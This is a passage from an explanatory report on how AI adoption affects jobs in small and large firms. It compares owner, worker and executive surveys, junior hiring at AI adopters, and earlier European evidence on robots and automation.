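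About 21% of the firms planning to train workers expected AI to increase or reduce their headcount, compared with 8% of the other firms. About 7.4% of those planning to train expected an increase, compared with 4.1% of the others, though that difference could be due to chance. Firms planning to train were also more often unsure. In a footnote, Bharier and colleagues add that training plans did not significantly predict expected staffing when the analysis used the whole scale from large cuts to large increases. The safest conclusion is that firms planning to train were more likely to expect AI to change their staffing and expected cuts more often than increases, though most expected no cut.

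All of this concerns intentions, and firms may plan more training than they deliver. In New York in 2024, 53% of service firms that planned to use AI expected to retrain workers within six months. A year later, just over a third of firms using AI said they had retrained workers in the previous six months. This is not a direct test, because the two periods do not overlap and the groups of firms differ, but the gap suggests caution about assuming that planned training took place.

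Bharier and colleagues argue that governments supporting retraining should not assume that employers who train will preserve jobs. That advice holds under either explanation. It does not follow that training causes cuts. Nor does it follow that governments should withhold support from firms that reduce staff, because the remaining workers may need the training most.

### What training does for the people who receive it

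None of these surveys followed trained workers to see whether they kept their jobs. The research that the OECD cites in favour of AI training concerns other benefits, which do not guarantee job security. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that training from employers significantly increased workers' use of generative AI and narrowed the differences in use between demographic groups. An OECD survey of workers in finance and manufacturing, published in 2023, found that those with training were more likely to say AI had improved their working conditions.

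Employers choose whom to train, so checking who keeps their job after training cannot show on its own whether training protects jobs. An owner who intends to cut one of two clerks will probably send the other on the course, and that clerk will stay even if the course made no difference. A fairer test would offer training at random to some of the small firms that want it, then compare staff numbers and departures in both groups a year or two later. It would need to count everyone employed at the start, including people who were not trained, because training could protect one clerk's job by making the other easier to cut.

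## What do workers in small firms expect from AI?

Workers in small American firms mostly say AI helps with the work they already do. It is less clear whether they expect to lose their jobs to it, because surveys about job loss cover employers of every size and rarely report results for small ones separately.

### How employees of small firms use AI

The best source on these workers is the Main Street AI Monitor, a survey that Ipsos ran for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation from 8 to 11 May 2026. The 1,070 respondents worked for American businesses or other non-government organisations with 2 to 499 employees. Ipsos drew them from a panel that it recruits by random sampling rather than open sign-up.

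Half of the respondents used AI at work. Of those, 64% said they mainly used it for drafting, summarising and brainstorming, and 26% used it for recurring tasks. Only 6%, or about 3% of all workers in small firms, used it to automate workflows with little human involvement.

The foundation concludes that the vast majority are using AI to get more done, "not to automate themselves out of a job". But its published results don't cover job security, and the owner, not the employee, decides whether to keep a job.

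Workers and owners broadly agree about what happens when AI saves time or improves the work. The table compares the workers' answers with those of the owners in the foundation's other survey.

| What employees do with the gain | Workers | Owners |
|---|---|---|
| Do more or better work | 59% | 65% |
| Learn, plan or review existing work | 43% | 56% |
| Avoid overtime or extra hours | 28% | 36% |
| Take on stretch assignments or new responsibilities | 27% | 38% |
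| Take breaks or do personal tasks | 23% | 30% |

The owners' figures are higher in every row, perhaps because an owner can say yes if even one employee fits the description, while workers answer only for themselves. Half of the workers use AI, so the 27% who take on new responsibilities are at most about 14% of all workers in small firms.

The Monitor's published results do not show how many hours AI saves. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 33% of American workers in general save at least an hour a week. The 9% who save eight hours or more account for over half of all the hours saved. The invented office manager who saved 9.8 hours a week would be unusual. If small firms follow the same pattern, a ten-person firm would have about one such worker, and most of the others would save little or nothing.

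In many small firms, employees began using AI without being told to. In the Monitor, 19% of workers said that employees trying out tools had mostly driven adoption, while 11% credited guidance from the organisation. Fwu and Cosar report that 19% of owners said employees had mostly driven adoption, but 29% credited the leadership. They suggest that owners think they set the direction, while employees experience adoption as day-to-day experimentation. An owner who does not know how much time an employee saves with ChatGPT is unlikely to plan a job cut based on that saving.

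AI use was lower in the smallest firms, at 43% of workers in firms with two to nine employees, compared with 59% in firms with 100 to 249. The foundation describes these as shares of businesses, but the respondents were workers. The barriers to using AI that workers named included privacy or security (47%) and uncertainty about how AI applied to their business (41%). The foundation plans to run the survey every quarter but does not appear to have published a second wave by early December 2026.

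### How many workers fear losing their jobs

Estimates of workers' fear of AI depend heavily on the survey question. The table shows four American surveys of workers at employers of all sizes, so the results may not describe small firms.

| Source | Period | What the survey measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Fed | December 2025 | Share worried about losing their job due to AI | 10% |
| Kemp | February 2026 | Share who think AI or automation is likely to eliminate their job within five years | 18% |
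| Hartley and colleagues | 2025 to March 2026 | Average chance workers give of losing their job to generative AI within two years | 20% |
| Saad | Published September 2026 | Share who worry that technology could make their job obsolete | 27% |

Fear is growing on the two measures that can be compared over time. In the Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, the share was 5% a year earlier. The 27% is up seven points from the year before, according to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026). The 18% comes from another Gallup survey, of 23,717 employees. Kemp reports in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* that this share rises to 23% in organisations that have adopted AI.

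The 20% is the average chance workers gave of losing their job, not the share who expect to lose it. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, asked people to name a chance between 0 and 100%. People who used generative AI at work gave an average of 25%, and those who did not gave 18%. Yet 53% of non-users put the chance below 5%, so the other 47% must have given an average of about 33% to 38%. Although the typical non-user is not very worried, a large minority are.

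Some respondents probably didn't use the scale precisely. In a 2024 survey by the New York Fed, American workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason over the next year at 13% on average, or about 24% over two years. If both averages were accurate forecasts, generative AI would account for more than four-fifths of the job losses workers expect.

Experience with AI seems to increase fear of job loss. Hartley and colleagues found that ten more hours of AI use a week went with a 3.2-point rise in the perceived chance of job loss, even among people of similar backgrounds in the same broad occupation. AI users with above-median fear were less likely than other users to use it for writing (34% compared with 49%) and more likely to use it for programming, mathematics and technology design. Hartley and colleagues infer that people become afraid when they watch AI do a central part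 of their job. Alternatively, employers who want to cut labour costs may push their staff to use AI more, in which case the fear would come from the employers' plans.

Most AI users in small firms use it mainly to draft, summarise and brainstorm, so they may be less afraid than the average user. This is only an inference from two separate surveys, and it would not apply to a small software firm whose staff use AI to write code.

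The Boston Fed found that, among workers with some exposure to AI, those who neither agreed nor disagreed that it had made them more productive had an estimated 21% likelihood of worrying about their job, compared with 6% for both those who strongly agreed and those who strongly disagreed. The middle group was also the most likely to report new and unmanageable expectations at work, at 19%. The researchers think these workers have handed some tasks to AI without getting much benefit and feel they are falling behind.

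Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports that 10% of workers earning less than $50,000 believe AI will replace their job altogether, compared with 5% of high earners. Among Black workers, 12% believe this, compared with 4% of white workers. Groundwork is an advocacy group, but Ipsos did the fieldwork in June 2026 with a probability sample of 1,533 people.

### Personal risk and the size of the firm

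Employees are more hopeful than executives about how AI will affect staff numbers at their firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports how about 3,000 Americans answered questions on AI in the December 2025 Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, a monthly survey of working-age people. The employees expected AI to raise staff numbers at their firms by about 0.5% over three years, whereas American executives expected a fall. The employees also expected AI to raise sales per worker by 0.9%. Together the two figures imply that they expected AI to raise sales by about 1.4%, enough to add a few jobs even though each worker would sell more.

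The 0.5% is an average of answers chosen from a short list, so hardly any respondent will have had that figure in mind. Yotzov and colleagues scored executives' answers as 2.5% for a small change and 7.5% for a large one (more than 5%). If they scored employees' answers the same way, an average of 0.5% could mean that 20 in every 100 employees expected a small increase and the other 80 expected no change.

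A firm can grow while some of its workers lose their jobs. For example, a 20-person firm that dismisses two clerks and hires three salespeople grows by 5%. This cannot be the whole explanation, though. If AI displaced 200 of every 1,000 workers, it would have to create 205 other jobs at the same firms for employment to rise by 0.5%. Few employees probably expect that much turnover.

Much of the difference probably comes from how the surveys measured expectations. A minority of very worried people can pull up an average probability, since each can answer anything up to 100%. On the question about staff numbers, someone who expects the firm to close would count as −7.5%, the same as someone who expects it to lose 6% of its staff. The questions also covered different periods, two years in one survey and three in the other. Hartley and colleagues included freelancers and the self-employed, while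 Yotzov and colleagues limited these results to wage and salary employees.

In the Boston Fed's survey, only 10% of workers were worried about their own job, but 60% expected AI to cause layoffs or reduce the number of workers in their industry. In trade, manufacturing and transportation, the figures were 3% and 65%. The gap may exist because a few layoffs anywhere in an industry are enough to make the second expectation correct. Many workers also expected AI to create new positions, including 54% in firm services and 55% in leisure services.

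### How many say they have lost a job to AI

Far fewer workers report having lost a job to AI than fear losing one. The sociologist Dixon commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 1,250 employed Americans between 30 July and 4 August 2026. About 3%, or fewer than 40 people, said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% said they had earned a promotion or advancement related to AI (Dixon, 2026, *ChatGPT said you’d lose your jobs right now*).

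The 3% is too low in one respect, because the sample included only people with jobs and so missed anyone who had lost a post to AI and was still looking for work. The unemployment rate, 4.1% that July, gives a rough limit to this error. Out of 1,000 people in the labour force, 959 would have been employed, and 3% of those is 29. If all 41 unemployed people had also lost their last job to AI, the total would be 70, or 7%. If a fifth of them had, it would be just under 4%. These figures still leave out people who gave up looking for work.

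A survey that includes people without jobs supports the concern. Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact*, which describes the poll for Groundwork, reports that unemployed people were more likely to feel AI was already harming their line of work. Some may have blamed AI for a layoff that had other causes.

Workers, like owners, cannot always tell why a job ended. Dixon's question gave the automation of a person's tasks as an example, so someone whose employer had lost its customers to AI might have answered no. Conversely, if 1% of respondents ticked yes by mistake, they would make up a third of the reported losses.

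Even so, workers' fears far exceed their experience. A 20% chance over two years averages about 10 percentage points a year, while 3% since 2023 averages less than one. Using the 7% limit would raise the second figure to only about two.

Hartley and colleagues also looked for a rise in layoffs in occupations more exposed to AI and found no statistically significant one through November 2025. However, their data are compatible with an increase of up to about 0.37 percentage points in the share of workers who become unemployed each month, for each ten-point rise in predicted AI use. That share is normally about 1.1%, so it could have risen by up to a third. Job postings showed no significant fall either, except when the researchers used a measure of exposure that draws on actual AI use. Postings then fell by about 11% for each ten-point rise in predicted use. The researchers distrust this result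 because firms that were already cutting costs may have adopted AI faster.

Workers could still be right about the next two years, because someone who uses AI agents every day may see a job cut coming before it appears in any statistics.

### Differences by employer size and country

There is little evidence on whether workers in small firms are more or less afraid than other workers. Their more varied work might make them feel safer, or they might feel less safe because a small firm can fail after losing a few customers. Hartley and colleagues did not ask about employer size. Yotzov and colleagues do not split employees' answers by firm size, although WFH Research's *August 2026 SWAA Questionnaire* (2026) shows that the survey now includes a question about it, with separate answer options for fewer than 10 employees and for 10 to 49.

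The closest evidence is Gallup's February survey, which asked workers about staffing changes they had seen rather than changes they feared. Across organisations of all sizes, 34% of employees whose organisation had adopted AI said it was hiring and expanding, and 23% said it was cutting staff. At other organisations, the figures were 28% and 16%. Kemp notes that both kinds of change were also more common at small and midsized employers that had adopted AI than at those that had not. Reports of cuts (33%) exceeded reports of expansion (30%) only at AI adopters with at least 10,000 employees. The question covered staffing changes for any reason, so the results do not show that AI caused them.

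Outside the United States, the main evidence is a survey by the payroll company ADP of more than 39,000 workers in 36 markets. TechRadar's *The world of work is changing fast* (2026) reports that 25% of British workers strongly agreed that their job was safe, compared with 21% in Europe and 22% worldwide. In what appear to be the British results, 36% of workers at mid-sized companies felt safe, compared with 22% at large ones. In Europe as a whole, workers at large companies were more likely to feel safe than those at mid-sized ones. TechRadar gives no figure for small companies.

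TechRadar presents these results as a sign of worry about AI, but workers judged a broader statement. According to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Only one in five workers feel their job is safe*, it was about whether a job was "safe from elimination", which could include elimination because of a recession or the firm closing. The 22% counts only workers who strongly agreed, so the other 78% were not necessarily afraid.

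## Does AI cost more jobs in larger firms?

Finance executives at large American companies expect AI to reduce their staff slightly in 2026, while those at smaller ones expect hardly any change. The difference was much smaller in the same executives' accounts of 2025. Most of the evidence that AI leads larger firms to cut more jobs consists of forecasts, though there are good reasons to expect that it will.

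### What finance chiefs reported

The most detailed figures by firm size come from a survey of nearly 750 finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, between November 2025 and January 2026 (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*). The executives estimated how much AI had changed total employment at their company in 2025 and how much they expected it to change in 2026 because of AI. Most of them belong to a panel run by Duke University and two regional Federal Reserve Banks. The median company had 118 employees, and 22% of companies had at least 500, the threshold the researchers used to separate large firms from small ones.

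Executives chose from ranges, such as a fall of 1 to 5%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each range. They then related the answers to the natural logarithm of the number of employees, allowing for differences between sectors. Among firms investing in AI, including those that only pay for subscriptions, the change in employment was 0.10 percentage points lower in 2025 for each increase of one log unit, or about 2.7 times as many employees, and 0.29 points lower in the forecasts for 2026.

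A firm with 2,000 employees is 100 times as large as one with 20, which is a difference of 4.6 log units:

gap in 2025 = 4.6 × 0.10 ≈ 0.5 percentage points

expected gap in 2026 = 4.6 × 0.29 ≈ 1.3 percentage points

Converting these gaps into numbers of jobs also requires a starting point. Investing firms expected an average change of −0.15% in 2026. If that average applies to a firm of the sample's median size, the slope implies roughly the following:

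| Employees | Expected change in 2026 | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +0.4% | +0.07 |
| 70 | 0% | 0 |
| 118 | −0.15% | −0.2 |
| 500 | −0.6% | −3 |
| 2,000 | −1.0% | −19 |

The gain in small firms equals one extra job for every 14 firms with 20 employees. The loss in large firms is also modest, since many firms lose more than 1% of their staff to ordinary departures in a month.

The gap for 2025 nearly disappears when Baslandze and colleagues include firms that do not invest in AI and split the sample in two at 500 employees. The average effect is then close to zero in both groups. For 2026, the large firms expected a fall of 0.7% on average and the small ones a rise of 0.08%. Because the researchers counted a fall of 1 to 5% as 3%, the large firms' average could mean that about 23 in every 100 expected a small cut and the rest expected no change. The small firms' average could come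 from three in every 100 expecting a small increase.

Firm size also affects the estimate of national job losses. The average firm in the sample expected AI to reduce its employment by 0.1% in 2026. When the researchers weighted the answers to match the American economy, with larger employers counting for more, the expected fall was almost 0.4%, or about 502,000 jobs. The 95% range is wide, from 78,000 to 925,000.

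Among firms that did not invest in AI, there was no link between size and employment effects. This suggests that executives at large firms are not just more pessimistic about AI regardless of their own firm's investment. But this is weak evidence, because a firm of any size that spends nothing on AI has little reason to report an effect. Only about 6% of the large firms, or around nine, expected to spend nothing on AI in 2026.

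### The shift away from clerical work

Executives expected a clearer change in the mix of jobs than in the total number. On average, they expected the share of their staff in routine clerical roles, such as data entry, to fall by 0.8 percentage points in 2026 and 2.2 points by 2028. They expected the share in skilled technical roles, such as engineers and data analysts, to rise by 0.6 and 1.4 points over the same periods.

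The clerical decline is larger in bigger firms. Baslandze and colleagues conclude that large firms will shed clerical staff while small ones keep theirs and add technical staff. That is roughly right for 2026 but less so for 2028, because by then small firms expect to cut their clerical share about half as much as large firms do. By the same method as in the table above, a 20-person firm would reduce its clerical share by about 0.5 points in 2026 and 1.6 points by 2028, compared with about 1.2 and 3.1 points for a 2,000-person firm.

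An occupation's share of a firm's staff can fall without anyone losing a job. If a firm with 20 employees, four of them clerks, hires two engineers and keeps all four clerks, the clerical share drops from 20% to 18%. In a 20-person firm, a decline of 1.6 percentage points equals only about a third of one job.

The executives described in their own words which roles AI would replace and which it would enhance. Research assistants sorted the answers into occupations, and the researchers calculated an index for each:

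index = number of firms that mention replacement ÷ number of firms that mention enhancement

| Occupation group | Index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 2.03 |
| Business and financial | 0.83 |
| Computer and information technology | 0.60 |
| Legal | 0.47 |
| Production | 0.31 |
| Sales | 0.30 |
| Management | 0.14 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.10 |

Office support is the only group in which replacement outnumbers enhancement, by about two to one. The index probably overstates replacement somewhat, because a firm that mentioned both for the same occupation counted only as replacing it. It also counts mentions, so a firm replacing one clerk has the same weight as one replacing 100.

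Still, the descriptions fit the numbers the executives gave. Half of all firms wrote that AI would replace no roles, and they expected it to raise employment by 0.2% in 2026. The 44% that described at least some replacement expected a fall of 0.55%, or about one job in 180. The *Internet Appendix to "Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce"* (2026) adds that firms which described AI as replacing office staff expected larger job cuts in 2026. It reports no clear link of this kind for any other occupation group.

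### What other surveys find about size

S&P Global, which sells business data and research, found a similar split in the forecasts of companies around the world. De Lima, Johnston and Malin describe special questions on AI that S&P Global added to its Purchasing Managers' Index survey. They report a net balance, the percentage of firms that increased their workforce because of AI minus the percentage that reduced it. A balance of −5 could mean that 5% of firms cut staff and none added any, or that 20% cut and 15% added. The balance does not show how many jobs were involved.

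| Net balance, percentage points | Past 12 months | Next 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | −5 | −2 |
| Small firms | | +3 |
| Medium-sized firms | | +2 |
| Large firms | −8 | −13 |

The overall figures allow a rough estimate for the two empty cells. The forecast balances of +3, +2 and −13 average −2 only if large firms have a weight of about 29%. If large firms had the same weight in the past year's figure, the combined balance for small and medium-sized firms was about −4. That is only about four points above the large firms' −8, whereas the gap in the forecasts is about 15 points. On this estimate, small and medium-sized firms had cut jobs more often than they hired in the past year but expected the reverse in the coming year.

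The evidence on size is different again in Europe. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lebastard and Sondermann, 2026), a post on the European Central Bank's blog, used a 2025 survey of about 5,000 euro-area firms. Firms whose employees used AI were as likely to be adding staff as similar firms that did not use it. Firms that used AI heavily were about 4% more likely to be adding staff, and firms that invested in AI were nearly 2% more likely. These figures appear to be percentage points, so if 20% of comparable firms were adding staff, about 24% of heavy users would be.

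Lebastard and Sondermann write that small firms drive the positive effect of AI on employment and that AI is neutral for employment at large firms. They do not make clear whether they mean heavy use, investment or both, and they give no figures for the two groups. Their finding is consistent with the American survey's finding that AI is better for jobs in small firms, but it does not support the claim that large firms are cutting jobs.

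The European survey also used a different method. The researchers compared total employment changes at firms with different levels of AI use, rather than asking firms to judge how AI had affected their staff numbers. This avoids relying on owners' guesses about causes, but growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI. The researchers therefore compared firms with similar changes in turnover, profits and investment. That solves part of the problem, but it may also leave out of the estimate any hiring that AI made possible by raising sales.

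The comparison of heavy users rests on few firms. In *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, a longer study of the same survey, Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues report that only 7% of firms described their AI use as significant. In an analysis of about 5,300 firms, that is roughly 370, with fewer in each size group. They found no evidence that AI users were cutting staff, but they warn that data from a single point in time cannot rule out that AI will displace workers later.

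### Why larger firms might cut more

Baslandze and colleagues' first explanation is that large firms have more people doing the same narrow work. This fits the earlier example, where the hours saved add up to whole jobs among 20 clerks but not for a single office manager. A large department may also have enough turnover to shrink without dismissing anyone.

A larger wage bill also makes looking for savings more worthwhile. Suppose AI could save 2% of labour costs, but only after a reorganisation that costs $50,000 whatever the firm's size. With average pay of $60,000, a firm of 2,000 would save $2.4 million a year, and a firm of 20 would save $24,000. The small firm would need more than two years to recover the cost, so its owner may prefer to use the time AI saves for something else.

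The finance chiefs' stated motives partly support this. On a scale from 0 (not important) to 4 (extremely important), large firms that invested in AI rated reducing labour costs at 2.30 on average, and small firms rated it at 1.86. However, large firms rated every motive higher than small firms did, so part of the gap may reflect how strongly they feel about AI in general. Both groups rated production efficiency well above labour costs.

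In the European data, Lebastard and Sondermann found that firms using AI to reduce labour costs hired less and laid off more people, while firms using it for research and innovation accounted for the overall growth in employment. Only 15% of AI users named labour costs as a reason, too few to outweigh the hiring at other firms. If large firms are more likely to use AI for this reason, that would help explain the gap between large and small firms, but the published results do not break down the reasons by firm size.

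Small firms may also have more room to grow. De Lima and colleagues report that these firms often use AI to take on more work with the same team, then hire generalists as the business expands. In the American survey, firms whose main reasons for investing included reaching or serving customers better had larger gains in revenue per worker, and Baslandze and colleagues think this result comes mainly from smaller firms. A ten-person firm that finds new customers may have to hire, even if each employee now gets more done.

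In-house systems could also contribute to job losses at larger firms, since the British survey found more job cuts at small firms with bespoke AI. In the American survey, large firms planned to spend 31% of their 2026 AI budgets on developing their own systems, compared with 24% at small firms. The difference is modest and comes from only 183 responses. De Lima and colleagues report that organisations with at least 10,000 employees were significantly more likely to have a formal AI programme, and 44% of them had a clear, documented strategy. A company with such a programme can plan staff numbers around AI, whereas a small firm may not know how much time AI is saving its employees.

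Heavier use of AI is a less convincing explanation. The median large American firm expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026 and the median small one $12,500, but median spending per employee was higher in small firms, at $357 compared with $258. In the euro area, Ferrando and colleagues found that 87% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 60% of those with fewer than ten. Yet only 7 to 8% of firms in every size group used it significantly, which is about one in eight AI users among the smallest firms and one in 12 among the largest. If large firms cut more jobs, the reason is probably how they organise work and what they want from AI, rather than how much they use it.

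### Firms with dedicated AI staff

Some studies identify firms that have adopted AI by looking for employees whose job is to build or install AI systems. This method mostly picks up larger firms, because a ten-person business that subscribes to ChatGPT rarely needs such an employee.

Hampole and colleagues searched online CVs for employees who worked on AI at listed American companies and found that AI use rose with firm size in every major sector. Their method misses firms that buy AI from outside suppliers. They cite survey data in which 49% of firms that used AI intensively did their own AI research and development. Weighted by employment, the share was 77%, so in-house development is more typical of large employers.

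The study's distinction between a job's average exposure to AI and the concentration of that exposure in a few tasks also bears on firm size. For example, two hypothetical clerks might each divide their time equally among four tasks. AI can do a quarter of each of the first clerk's tasks, and all of one of the second clerk's tasks but none of the others. Average exposure is 25% in both cases. But the second clerk can hand over one task completely and spend the time on the three that still need a person, whereas AI can do part of every task in the first clerk's job.

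The study's estimates imply that if concentration and average exposure both rose by one standard deviation, the rise in concentration would offset only around half of the damage that higher average exposure does to the occupation.

Clerks in large firms are probably more often like the first clerk, and office managers in small firms are probably more often like the second. Hampole and colleagues did not measure this difference, because they took each occupation's tasks from a national database, which lists the same tasks for a bookkeeper in a five-person firm as for one in a multinational.

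Firms that adopted AI grew enough to largely offset their losses in exposed occupations, but some losses appeared elsewhere. Food preparation workers, for example, have little direct exposure to AI, yet their share of employment fell because their employers seldom adopted AI and grew more slowly. A small restaurant could therefore lose jobs because of a technology it does not use, although slower growth does not necessarily mean job cuts.

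### Junior hiring at AI adopters

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used job advertisements instead of CVs to identify firms that had adopted generative AI. They searched nearly 200 million American postings for terms such as "ChatGPT", then used a language model to pick out jobs that involved putting generative AI into a firm's operations. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one such job by March 2025. Of the 281,111 firms, 10,433 (3.7%) had done so. Adopters had 546 employees on average, compared with 108 at the other firms.

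Until the end of 2022, junior employment followed similar trends in the two groups. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower than expected from the trend in the other group. For an adopter of average size with the average junior share of 41%, that is about 20 junior jobs. Senior employment had no similar break in trend. The drop in junior employment came mainly from reduced hiring, and junior staff at adopters became less likely to leave. The losses were largest in junior occupations that are highly exposed to AI.

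The decline in junior employment began in the first quarter of 2023, before most of the firms that count as adopters had advertised for AI staff, which raises doubt about whether adoption caused it. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers reduced hiring because they expected AI to do junior work soon. These firms, many of them in technology and professional services, may instead have been reversing their hiring boom from the pandemic. A second analysis, which lines firms up by the date of their first AI advertisement, provides evidence against the pandemic explanation. It shows no decline in junior employment before that date and a fall of about 8% two years after it.

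This is good evidence that medium-sized and large adopters hired fewer juniors, but it does not establish that small adopters did any better. The data leave out firms that made fewer than 20 hires between January 2021 and March 2025, and therefore most of the smallest employers. Hosseini and Lichtinger also point out that they miss "silent" adoption, where staff use AI without a formal project. A small design studio that stopped hiring juniors because of ChatGPT would be in the comparison group, if it was in the data at all, and would reduce the estimated effect.

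The Ramp study found the opposite, a rise in entry-level jobs at firms that spent heavily on AI. Those firms were much smaller, which might explain the different result. But there are other possible reasons, such as the two studies' different definitions of adoption.

### How well does the size gap hold up?

The US Census Bureau's survey from the winter of 2025–26 is the strongest evidence that no gap has opened between larger and smaller firms so far. Among its roughly 21,000 AI users, the shares reporting gains or losses in employment were similar across firm sizes. The survey of finance chiefs, taken at about the same time, had fewer than 750 respondents. The Census survey did not measure the size of the cuts, but it should have shown any big difference in how often firms had made them.

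The finance survey has few very large companies. About 160 of its firms had at least 500 employees, and only about 70 had more than 1,800. The results for the largest employers therefore depend on a small number of executives, and the charts that show the slopes give no margin of error. AI-related cuts may be concentrated in giant companies, with little difference between a firm of 50 and a firm of 800. Gallup's survey offers some support for this, since employees reported cuts more often than expansion only at the very largest AI adopters. Those reports covered changes made for any reason, not only AI.

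The small firms in the survey tend to be larger than the typical American employer. Many of the firms with fewer than 500 employees have 100 or more, while half of American employers have only a handful of staff and no finance executive. The survey's pattern by firm size is therefore weak evidence about a café or a two-person plumbing business.

Optimism may also widen the predicted gap between small and large firms. Baslandze and colleagues acknowledge that personal optimism can influence survey answers, and an owner who is planning for growth may credit AI with hiring that would have happened anyway. The estimate from S&P Global's figures also suggests optimism, because smaller firms appear to have had a negative balance in the past year but forecast a positive one. If their forecasts prove as wrong as that shift suggests, the gap in 2026 will be much smaller than either survey predicts.

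Finally, job losses may just come later in small firms. About half of the small firms in the finance survey had invested in AI by 2025, but around 83% expected to spend money on it in 2026, so many were predicting the effects of tools they had barely used. A firm in its first year with AI may need extra time for training and checking, and may only find out later which work it no longer needs people for.

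The clerical forecasts suggest that delay explains part of the gap. For 2026, the expected decline in the clerical share at a 20-person firm is about 40% of the decline at a 2,000-person firm. By 2028 it is just over half, although the gap in percentage points would still be growing. Some of the difference could also be permanent, because a small firm will still have fewer people doing identical work however long it has used AI. But a firm that adopts AI in 2026 can start with agents that handle a whole process, which early adopters could not, so its first years may differ from theirs.

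## What did robots and earlier automation do to jobs in small and large firms?

Firms were buying robots and other automated machinery for decades before ChatGPT, so economists can track what happened to jobs for years after a purchase. In most studies, firms that automated added workers. In two recent studies that compare adopters by size, small firms grew while larger ones shrank. But rivals of the firms that automated often lost jobs, and long-serving workers could lose out even at growing firms. The data cover European firms between 1990 and 2023, most of them manufacturers.

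### Which firms bought robots

Industrial robots are programmable machines that handle objects, for example to weld or pack them. In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) identified 598 firms that bought robots between 2010 and 2015, out of 55,390 French manufacturers. These buyers were 1% of the firms but had 20% of manufacturing employment. The *Online Appendix for "Competing with Robots"* gives the numbers by firm size.

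| Employees in 2010 | Firms | Robot buyers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 34,280 | 37 | 0.1% |
| 10 to 250 | 19,975 | 380 | 1.9% |
| 250 to 5,000 | 1,114 | 169 | 15.2% |
| More than 5,000 | 21 | 12 | 57.1% |

The count of robot buyers probably misses some small firms, because firms that imported less than €460,000 of goods a year from the rest of the EU did not have to report those imports. That is enough to buy four or five robots at roughly €100,000 each.

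The fixed cost of automation helps to explain the pattern. In a model by Mileni Munari, larger firms automate more tasks because they can spread that cost over more output.

*Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) used an annual survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that adopted robots already had higher output and productivity before they did so, and exporters adopted more often than other firms. Among firms of the same size, those with more skilled workforces were less likely to adopt robots, probably because robots could replace less of their work.

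Simple comparisons of firms with and without robots can therefore mislead. Among almost 100 Spanish firms that stayed in the survey throughout, the number of jobs grew by over 50% between 1998 and 2016 at those that had adopted robots by 1998, and fell by over 20% at those that never did. Much of that gap probably reflects existing differences between the firms that chose robots and those that didn't, since Koch and colleagues' adjusted estimate of the job gain from adoption is only about 10%.

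### Jobs at the firms that automated

The studies differ mainly in how they deal with this problem. In France, Acemoglu and colleagues compared robot buyers with firms of similar initial size and productivity in the same industry and area. Koch and colleagues gave more weight to the Spanish non-adopters that most resembled adopters. In *Anatomy of Automation*, Baksy, Chandler and Lambert (2025) took British plants that first used robots or computer-controlled (CNC) tools for cutting and shaping materials, and compared them with other plants in their industry.

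*New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand* (Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri, 2022) compared Finnish manufacturers that won a technology subsidy with applicants that narrowly missed out. *The dynamics of automation adoption* (Bisio, Cuzzola and colleagues, 2025), on Italy, and *Automation, Firm size and Skill Groups* (Tiedtke, 2025), on Portugal, are the two studies that split adopters by size. Both used data on imports of automated equipment. The Portuguese study compared each adopter with firms that automated later.

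| Study | Country and period | Firms | Change in employment at adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | France, 2010–15 | Manufacturers of all sizes | About +11% (hours) |
| Koch and colleagues | Spain, 1990–2016 | Manufacturers with at least 10 workers | About +10% |
| Baksy and colleagues | UK, 2005–23 | Manufacturing plants | About +6% (CNC), +8% (robots) |
| Hirvonen and colleagues | Finland, 1994–2018 | Manufacturers, mostly small and medium-sized | +23% |
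| Bisio and colleagues | Italy, 2011–19 | Importing firms | Small: about +5%; medium and large: about −4% |
| Tiedtke | Portugal, 2004–21 | Private firms outside finance | Under 50 staff: +21%; 50 or more: −25% (hours) |

The Italian and Portuguese figures are measured five years after a firm's main automation purchase. Tiedtke reports log changes of 0.190 and −0.292, which appear in the table as percentages.

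The difference between small and large firms helps explain why studies of automation disagree. The typical Portuguese adopter increased its hours by about 9%, averaged over the years after automation. When Tiedtke weighted each firm by its hours before automation, the average change was a fall of about 16%. There were 11,956 small adopters and 2,764 large ones, but the large ones employed most of the workers.

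Part of the Portuguese gap may arise because Tiedtke sorted firms by their headcount in the year before they automated. A firm that normally has 48 staff but has 52 that year counts as large, and then appears to lose jobs when it returns to normal. There is some sign of this in the data. Relative to the comparison firms, small adopters worked 1 to 3% more hours in earlier years than in the year used for sorting, and large adopters about 3% fewer. But these differences are much smaller than the later changes, and sorting firms by their size when they first entered the data reduced the estimates only slightly. The Italian estimates are also far smaller, so the direction of the split is better established than its size.

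The Portuguese study covers five types of technology, not just factory robots. Computers and other data-processing machines were the largest category of automation imports and dominated in services. For each type, hours worked rose in small firms that adopted the technology and fell or stayed the same in large ones. In small firms, the gains were greatest for workers with little education and those in routine manual jobs. Firms did not spend more on training per worker after they automated, so there is no sign that retraining explains the result.

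*Automation and the Workforce*, by Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, uses the 2019 Annual Business Survey of US firms. Tiedtke considers this kind of one-off data poorly suited to tracking employment, so it cannot establish whether small American adopters grew as Portuguese ones did.

### Why small Finnish manufacturers hired

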